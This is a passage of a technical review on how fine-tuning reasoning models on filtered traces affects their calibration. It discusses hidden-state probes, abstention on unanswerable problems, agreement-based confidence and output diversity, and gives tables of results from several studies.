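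To see whether the models had recognized the flaw, Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed traces at many points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the traces that went in circles, the model said "I don't know" at least once. The rate was lower for traces with invented facts. When the researchers instead asked why the question was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason. That request reveals that the question is flawed, so it tests whether a model can find a flaw when told there is one, which is easier than noticing it unprompted.

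Linear probes fitted on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems became more accurate as a trace went on, and most exceeded 80% by the end, compared with about 50% for guessing. Part of that rise may come from the text itself, since a trace that mentions missing information is easy to classify.

The best evidence comes from an intervention that left the models' parameters unchanged. A probe monitored each trace, and when it indicated that the problem was unanswerable, the system steered the model towards abstaining. Each cell gives the figure without the intervention, then the figure with it.

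| Student | Abstained on unanswerable problems | Abstained with the right reason | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% / 60.9% | 14.4% / 53.2% | 62.0% / 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% / 73.9% | 19.4% / 61.9% | 69.7% / 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% / 74.3% | 33.5% / 62.7% | 70.4% / 68.0% |

When the students abstained, they usually named the actual flaw in the problem. The probe could have led them to abstain, but it couldn't have given them the reason. So for many of these problems, the students could identify what was missing but by default didn't act on it.

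The doubt also appears to have been weaker in the failures. At the interruption points, the models assigned "I don't know" a lower probability, and gave that reply less often, in traces that ended in failure than in traces that ended in a correct abstention. For some problems, the model detected the flaw only weakly, so calling its doubt "unsaid" overstates how much doubt there was.

### Probes on students trained by distillation alone

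The Qwen3 models in the studies of stated confidence are an imperfect test of fine-tuning on traces. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the versions with up to 14 billion parameters as distilled students, trained first on the outputs of larger teachers and then by on-policy distillation. Unlike SFT on filtered traces, the second stage also trained the students on their own mistakes. The report's description conflicts with Xie and colleagues' statement that Qwen3 models finish with reinforcement learning.

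DeepSeek trained its student models with SFT alone. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, fitted probes to five of them. A long trace often reaches several intermediate answers before the final one, so they split each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark each intermediate answer right or wrong. Each probe used the last layer's hidden state at the end of a segment to predict whether that segment's answer was right. Some probes had an extra layer, but many of the best ones were linear. The table shows the probes' ECE on new questions from the datasets they were fitted on.

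| Student | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic (logic puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Fitting a probe on similar questions makes a low ECE likely, so AUROC is again more informative. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama student, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on the logic puzzles. SFT on filtered traces thus left a usable signal of correctness in the hidden states, at least for maths. By contrast, Ozaki and colleagues found that the answer-token probability of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student was no better than guessing at identifying errors, though they used different questions.

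The probes' probabilities were less well calibrated on harder problems. When Zhang and colleagues applied the Llama student's GSM8K and MATH probes to AIME, AUROC was 0.69 and 0.76, but ECE rose to 0.25 and 0.28. Zeng and colleagues measured a similar ECE, 0.24, for the 32-billion-parameter student's stated confidence on AIME. A distilled student's hidden states may therefore help to rank its answers without containing a probability that is well calibrated at every level of difficulty.

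The student also made little use of the signal, and kept checking answers after its hidden states indicated they were very likely right. When Zhang and colleagues stopped its MATH traces as soon as the probe gave an intermediate answer at least a 0.9 probability of being correct, the student used 19% fewer tokens and accuracy stayed at 88.6%.

Zhang and colleagues found a weaker signal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and suggest that training on long traces strengthened the student's ability to check itself. The comparison can't establish that, because the student started from the pretrained Llama model and the two models wrote very different text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), probes could recover correctness from several instruction-tuned models as well as from one distilled reasoning model, so the signal evidently doesn't depend on distillation.

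### A comparison before and after fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a model before and after ordinary SFT without reasoning traces. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several facts, and it became much less likely to decline questions it should have declined. They also fitted probes on the original model's hidden states to separate ordinary questions from questions with a false premise. The probes still worked well on the fine-tuned model without refitting, so the fine-tuning had changed what the model said but left this part of its internal representation largely intact.

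Shi and colleagues also report that the model's honesty rebounded after only 60 updates on examples of appropriate refusal, but most of the rebound could have come from refusing more questions of every kind, answerable or not. In their full results for this kind of retraining, the refusal rate on unanswerable questions exceeded the rate on answerable ones by an average of 33 points over five tests, compared with 31 points before. Li and Gu's training on one payphone problem is better evidence of quick recovery, because it worked only when the problem lacked a fact.

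Restoring old parameters had a larger effect. Shi and colleagues identified the neurons that mattered most for honest refusals and least for HotpotQA, restored the earlier values of those that had changed most, and made a small correction so that they fit the rest of the model. The average gap in refusal rates grew to 43 points, while HotpotQA accuracy fell only from 30.7% to 30.3%. On the false-premise test, however, the gap shrank from 23 to 18 points.

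This is the closest available match to the question about filtered traces, but the training answers were short. Also, a false premise is a property of the question, so a probe that detects false premises may not detect the model's uncertainty about its own answer.

### What a probe may be detecting

The same concern applies to most of these results, because a probe learns from labels. If questions about obscure people usually get wrong answers, a probe can score well by detecting obscurity, whether or not the model uses it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing each probe with a simple classifier that uses only features of the question, such as its length, subject and keywords. Only the probe's improvement over that classifier is evidence of information inside the model.

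*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* compared the probe with a classifier that used trace length, stated confidence, the number of hesitations and token probability. On the three datasets other than TriviaQA, the classifier's average AUROC was 0.697, versus about 0.81 for the probe. The probe was therefore detecting more than visible hesitation, but the comparison didn't account for the question's topic.

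Comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of question difficulty. Across 1,019 questions that Qwen3-14B sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, the probe's AUROC within a question was only 0.650, against 0.596 for stated confidence. Most of the probe's strength came from separating questions the model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. This is still useful for calibration, and a person's doubt often takes the same form ("I don't know much about this"), but it is much weaker evidence that the model can tell when a particular line of reasoning has failed.

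Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found a similar limit in arithmetic. They inserted a wrong intermediate result into multi-step problems and fitted probes to detect it. The probes detected the error with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model set-ups, including Qwen3-4B with reasoning mode on, but were close to chance at predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong. A model can therefore represent that an intermediate result is wrong without representing whether the error will affect its answer.

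For some errors, there may be no doubt to recover. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides LLaMA-3-8B's factual errors by whether they drew on a strong association with the subject. Saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago is an error that did, because the model strongly links him to the city. Methods based on internal signals detected errors without a strong association with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.48 to 0.69 for errors that came from one. After training to refuse, the model declined 82% of questions that had led to errors without a strong association and 33% of those that had led to errors with one. Qwen3-14B's probe failed in the same way on multiple-choice questions. When the model chose the same wrong answer however the options were ordered, the probe still gave that answer an average probability of 0.67.

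## Whether agreement between samples still signals correctness

Anyone can measure agreement by asking a model the same question several times and counting how many answers match, whereas reading hidden states requires access to the model's weights. Fine-tuning on filtered traces tends to make the answers more alike, which raises agreement confidence. This is an improvement if the answers converge on the right one, but if they converge on a wrong one, a user who relies on agreement will trust more mistakes than before.

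### Why agreement works

Suppose a model answers question *x* a total of *n* times and $y_i$ is the final answer of sample *i*. As a formula, agreement confidence is

$$c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\max_y \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}(y_i = y)$$

This share is some evidence of correctness because a question usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. Suppose a model is right in 40% of its samples. If the other 60% divide evenly among six wrong answers, two samples match on the right answer with probability 0.4² = 0.16 and on a wrong one with probability 6 × 0.1² = 0.06, so a matching pair is right 73% of the time. If all the wrong samples give the same answer, single-sample accuracy is still 40%, but the probability of a wrong match rises to 0.6² = 0.36. A matching pair is then right only 31% of the time, and the majority vote is wrong.

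Althoubi measures this scatter with a collision index, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question match. It is about 0.17 in the first case and 1 in the second. When he switched on the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models, the index rose in all ten comparisons. On MATH500, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509 for the 8-billion-parameter model. It also rose in all nine comparisons restricted to questions that both modes often got wrong. Agreement became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.952 to 0.918 for the same model on MATH500. But reasoning also made mistakes rarer. On average, the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

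Both modes used the same weights, so these results show how writing a trace affects agreement, separate from any effect of training on traces.

### What a rise in agreement can mean

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, the model's most common answer is correct on 60 before fine-tuning and makes up 60% of the samples on average. After fine-tuning, it makes up 85%.

| | Average agreement | Questions with the right most common answer | Gap |
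|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 60 | 0 points |
| After, no more questions right | 85% | 60 | 25 points |
| After, 15 more questions right | 85% | 75 | 10 points |

Agreement rises by 25 points in each of the last two rows. In one row the samples have only become more alike, while in the other the model's accuracy has also risen by 15 points. ECE is at least as large as the gap between average agreement and accuracy.

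We can't tell from single-sample accuracy which case applies. In the second row, if agreement is the same on every question and all the minority answers are wrong, single-sample accuracy rises from 0.6 × 60% = 36% to 0.6 × 85% = 51%, even though voting solves no additional questions.

Few studies publish average agreement, but their accuracy figures put limits on it. Let ρ be single-sample accuracy and *M* the share of questions on which the most common answer is right. Where that answer is right, agreement equals the share of right samples. Where it is wrong, agreement is at least that share and at most 1. Average agreement $\bar c$ therefore satisfies

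$$\rho \;\le\; \bar c \;\le\; \rho + (1 - M)$$

Fu and colleagues reported that R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored 76.9% on AIME 2025 with a single sample and 82.3% with majority voting. Its average agreement must therefore lie between 77% and 95%, so the model was on average at most 12 points overconfident. The range is wider, and so less useful, when a model's samples disagree more. In the three-stage study by Li and colleagues, voting raised the SFT model's accuracy from about 39% to 60%, so that model could have been anywhere from 21 points underconfident to 19 points overconfident.

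### Training on answers without reasoning

The best-known evidence that SFT makes samples too alike comes from Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3-8B on 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset and tested it on 500 others. The training targets were reference answers with no reasoning. The table shows the chance that at least one of several samples is right.

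| Passes over the data | 1 sample | 16 samples | 256 samples | About 4,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Single-sample accuracy rose with every pass, while the chance of finding a right answer among 256 samples fell by more than 20 points. Chen and colleagues explain this pattern with two invented models and two problems. One model always solves the first problem and never the second, so it scores 50% however many samples it draws. The other gives the right answer to each problem 10% of the time, so it scores 10% with one sample but 99.5% with 50.

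Confidence was measured as the probability of the greedy answer, which the model forms by taking the most probable token at each step. When the model answers without a trace, this probability is nearly the same as agreement confidence, the share of samples that give that answer. It rose towards 1 during training, and by the end only a small share of the highly confident answers were right. The model's first choice still tended to be right more often than its second, so voting remained better than picking a less common answer.

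Easy problems contributed most to the damage. Chen and colleagues calculated how a training step on new problems of each difficulty level would affect the model's chance of success with 256 samples. Early in the first pass, problems of every level raised that chance. Near the end of the pass, the second-easiest problems no longer raised it and the easiest ones lowered it. This matters for filtered traces because a correctness filter without a cap keeps far more traces from easy questions than from hard ones.

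Their remedy is a loss that aims for at least one right answer in *N* samples. If *p* is the probability the model gives to the reference answer, the loss and its gradient are

$$\ell_N = -\log\left(1 - (1-p)^N\right), \qquad \nabla \ell_N = \frac{N p (1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}\;\nabla(-\log p)$$

The fraction multiplies the ordinary SFT gradient and equals 1 when *N* = 1. With *N* = 256, it is 0.88 when *p* is 0.001, 0.21 when *p* is 0.01, and almost zero when *p* is 0.05. Training therefore stops raising an answer's probability once 256 samples would probably include it. Models trained this way were much less confident and did better with many samples, but worse with few. The loss isn't designed for calibration, since it does little to raise the model's confidence even on questions the model could answer reliably.

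### Training on reference solutions with reasoning

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the same pretrained model on MATH's reference solutions, including the reasoning. They compared ordinary SFT with an approximate version of their loss, using *N* = 64.

| Passes | Loss | 1 sample | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 4.3% | 30.2% | 51.2% |
| 1 | Modified | 5.0% | 34.2% | 55.3% |
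| 3 | Ordinary | 9.0% | 41.6% | 61.7% |
| 3 | Modified | 8.3% | 42.6% | 63.1% |
| 5 | Ordinary | 9.9% | 40.9% | 60.9% |
| 5 | Modified | 7.8% | 42.8% | 64.3% |

With ordinary SFT, the 64-sample score rose by about ten points between the first and third pass, then fell by 0.8, which is close to the standard errors of 0.4 and 0.6. Agreement confidence is the probability of the most common final answer, estimated from many sampled traces. It rose only slightly during training, much less than confidence had risen without reasoning.

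The steep decline in the first experiment is therefore a poor guide to training on reasoning traces. The second experiment is closer, but its training targets were reference solutions, not filtered traces sampled from a model. It also gives no ECE for agreement.

### Loss of diversity after training on traces

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small pretrained models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, for ten passes over 30,000 rephrased maths problems with solutions. They drew 100 traces per test question and measured their diversity directly. In Gemma-2-2B, longer training reduced the shares of distinct final answers on GSM8K and distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and made the traces less varied in meaning.

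Single-sample accuracy improved on average, but more questions had nearly all samples right or nearly all wrong. This split makes repeated sampling less useful even if average accuracy stays the same. With two samples per question, a model that is right half the time on every question finds a right answer 75% of the time, while a model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest does so 50% of the time. Agreement can mislead on questions where nearly all samples are wrong, because a model with few distinct answers will often repeat the same wrong one.

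Dang and colleagues recovered much of the lost diversity by averaging the final model's weights with those from the end of the first pass. On MATH500, the averaged Gemma model did 5% to 7% better than the final one when a majority vote or a separate scoring model chose among its samples. The averaged model's samples were more varied and gave better results, so the final model's samples had evidently become too alike.

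They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five passes on OpenThoughts-114K, whose R1 traces had passed checks on their answers. This setup is much closer to filtered-trace distillation. Diversity fell here too, but the harm was milder. On AIME 2024, single-sample accuracy rose at a steady rate, while the chance of at least one right answer in 16 or 32 samples kept rising but more slowly than before.

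Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) give a larger example in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They compared the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with a version fine-tuned on about 2.3 million traces from QwQ-32B and R1. They don't say whether a filter had removed wrong traces. Each cell gives the score before fine-tuning, then the score after.

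| Test | Greedy answer right | Most common of 16 answers right | At least one of 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.0% / 92% | 80.4% / 93.4% | 94.8% / at least 94% |
| MATH, geometry | 20.5% / 50% | 24.6% / 54.7% | 50.3% / 59.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 10.0% / 9.7% | 8.6% / 7.0% | 28.5% / 21.5% |

On GSM8K, the pretrained model could already find nearly every answer in 16 tries, and fine-tuning made it find them reliably. If greedy accuracy is a good approximation of single-sample accuracy, the earlier inequality implies that the pretrained model's average agreement was between 56% and 76%, below its voting accuracy of 80.4%. After fine-tuning, agreement was between 92% and 99%, and voting accuracy was 93.4%. The pretrained model was thus underconfident, as Nakkiran and colleagues found for pretrained models that reason step by step, and the rise in agreement was largely justified.

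On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, responses became more alike without becoming more accurate. The average semantic distance between two responses to a question fell from 0.353 to 0.119, and the chance that at least one of 16 responses was right fell by seven percentage points. Karouzos and colleagues argue that post-trained models converge on the misconception. All their models scored near 10%, which suggests strict grading, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

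Averaged over 15 tasks, this semantic distance fell by 62%. That figure overstates the change relevant to agreement because it also counts differences in wording between responses that reach the same answer. It can also understate the change, because the measure treats "the answer is 12" and "the answer is 14" as similar in meaning. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the fully trained model's traces, semantic distance stayed about the same, and they conclude that the loss of diversity is in the weights. Suppressing the traces did raise a second measure, which detects contradictions, from 0.70 to 0.87 on GSM8K. That fits Althoubi's finding that Qwen3 models give more varied wrong answers without reasoning.

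### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a model's own solutions

The selection arithmetic predicts that repeated rounds of filtering will concentrate a model's answers, and some evidence supports this. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) found that diversity fell steadily over several rounds of self-training, among wrong answers as well as right ones. However, a single round can leave diversity almost unchanged.

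In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on its own correct solutions to coding problems that it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. They then tested it on similarly hard problems from two other benchmarks. For some versions, they first asked the model to list different approaches and then to write a solution for each.

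| Training data | 1 sample | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Correct solutions from 4 independent samples | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| The same, sampled at temperature 1.5 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 8.0% |
| Correct solutions from 64 independent samples | 0.2% | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| Correct solutions from 4 listed approaches | 1.8% | 7.6% | 17.5% |
| Wrong solutions from 4 listed approaches | 1.1% | 5.4% | 14.8% |

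Ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in the second row, neither helped nor harmed the 64-sample score. One reason may be a shortage of data, because four independent samples solved only 42 of the 1,833 training problems. The variety of the traces mattered more than the filter, since training on varied approaches more than tripled the score when the solutions were correct and nearly tripled it when they were all wrong.

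Distillation also increased the number of problems the model could solve. With a longer token limit, independent samples from a 235-billion-parameter teacher gave a 64-sample score of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the student's own. The student scored 22.8% when it varied its approach. These scores don't measure agreement between samples, since two correct programs rarely match word for word.

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) also fine-tuned models on their own varied, unfiltered solutions, and the models then solved more problems when given 100 or more samples. The scores of a control trained on independent samples changed by only 0.7, 1.8 and −3.4 points on three coding benchmarks.

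*Beyond Human Data*, which capped the number of solutions per problem, reports the best result for filtered self-training. After fine-tuning, the pretrained PaLM 2-L was more likely to find a right answer at every number of samples tested. Majority voting with 64 samples per question scored 48.8% on MATH, up from 44.0%. Filtering for correctness therefore doesn't have to make voting less useful, at least with a cap.

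None of these studies reports the ECE of agreement confidence before and after rejection-sampling fine-tuning. For distillation, the nearest measurement is by Yao and colleagues, who found a slightly higher ECE in a DeepSeek student than in the pretrained model it was trained from.

### How reliable agreement is without such training

Models that were not fine-tuned on filtered traces also show high agreement on wrong answers, so this agreement alone does not show that filtered traces are the cause. Bahuguna (2026, *When Self-Consistency Backfires*) drew 64 samples from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond.

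| Agreement | Questions | Most common answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 56 | 33.9% |
| 50% to 75% | 83 | 27.7% |
| 75% to 100% | 59 | 52.5% |

In the highest bin, the model was overconfident by at least 22 points. Agreement also did not rank the lower two bins correctly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a similar problem in the much stronger GPT-4.1, which was wrong on 48% of the GPQA answers with at least 80% agreement.

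GPQA is a hard test for this signal because its wrong options are designed to be plausible, so samples can easily agree on the same mistake. Lucky guesses add to the difficulty. In Althoubi's study, Gemma-3-12B, which had no reasoning training, got 38.6% of these four-option questions right. If it either knew an answer or guessed at random, 53% of its right answers were luck, and no confidence signal could have achieved an AUROC above 0.735. Agreement between its samples achieved 0.605. Questions with short open-ended answers are an easier test. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) reports that a variant of voting is well calibrated on MATH, with an ECE close to that of ordinary agreement.

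The three-stage study and R1-0528-Qwen3-8B show that students trained on filtered traces still gain from voting, which would be impossible if their samples had become exact copies. But a small gain doesn't prove that samples have become copies, because an accurate model has little room to improve. In Althoubi's study, voting over eight samples on MATH500 added 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 for the others, yet both groups gained a quarter of the points still available. By the same calculation, fine-tuning on traces cut the Olmo model's gain on GSM8K from 55% of the available points to about 18%, but raised its gain on geometry from 5% to about 9%.

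If agreement became a weaker sign of correctness, confidence scores built on it would also become less reliable. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* trains a score to predict whether samples agree, which requires no answer key. The score's calibration error depends on how well it predicts agreement and how closely agreement tracks correctness. Training improves only the prediction of agreement, so the score would remain overconfident if a model kept repeating the same mistakes.

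### Sampling temperature and duplicates

Sampling temperature changes agreement without any training, because lowering it shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. Suppose a model answers with a single token and gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature *T*, each probability becomes proportional to $p^{1/T}$. The leading answer gets 60% of samples at a temperature of 1, about 73% at 0.6 and 52% at 1.5. Over a long trace, temperature acts on every token and can also change which answer is most common.

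Agreement figures from different papers are hard to compare because sampling temperatures vary. Karouzos and colleagues, Althoubi and the three-stage study sampled at a temperature of 0.6, Bahuguna at 0.7, and Dang and colleagues mostly at 0.8. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning requires the same temperature and number of samples for both versions.

In *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that raising the temperature lowered single-sample accuracy but improved majority votes when there were enough samples, with the best results often near 1. With few samples, lower temperatures worked better because the leading answer stood out sooner. They also derived that if the top answer's share exceeds the runner-up's by at least $1.16/\sqrt{n}$, there is about a 5% risk that chance put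 it first. The required lead is 29 points with 16 samples and 7 points with 256. Even with a sufficient lead, the model's most likely answer may be wrong.

Raising the temperature after training only partly makes up for lost diversity. Dang and colleagues found that a temperature of 1.5 made the final model's answers more varied but more often wrong, and that the model did not match the weight-averaged one at any temperature when given many samples. Raising the temperature while collecting training data worked better for Gurung and colleagues, but still helped much less than asking for different approaches.

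Removing duplicate traces before training has a similar purpose. If a model reaches the right answer by one method in 45 traces and by another in 5, training on all 50 teaches it to use the first method 90% of the time. Keeping one trace per method makes the two equally common. It also reduces the weight of easy questions, which tend to produce many near-identical traces. Chen and colleagues' results suggest this should limit overconfidence. But removing duplicates can't restore the wrong answers that the filter discarded.

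Agreement is measured by counting repeated answers, so duplicate samples should be kept. Duplicates are wasteful only when the aim is to offer several candidate answers. Dang and colleagues estimated that Gemma's two most probable distinct answers on GSM8K would include the right one 76% of the time, compared with 57% for two ordinary samples.
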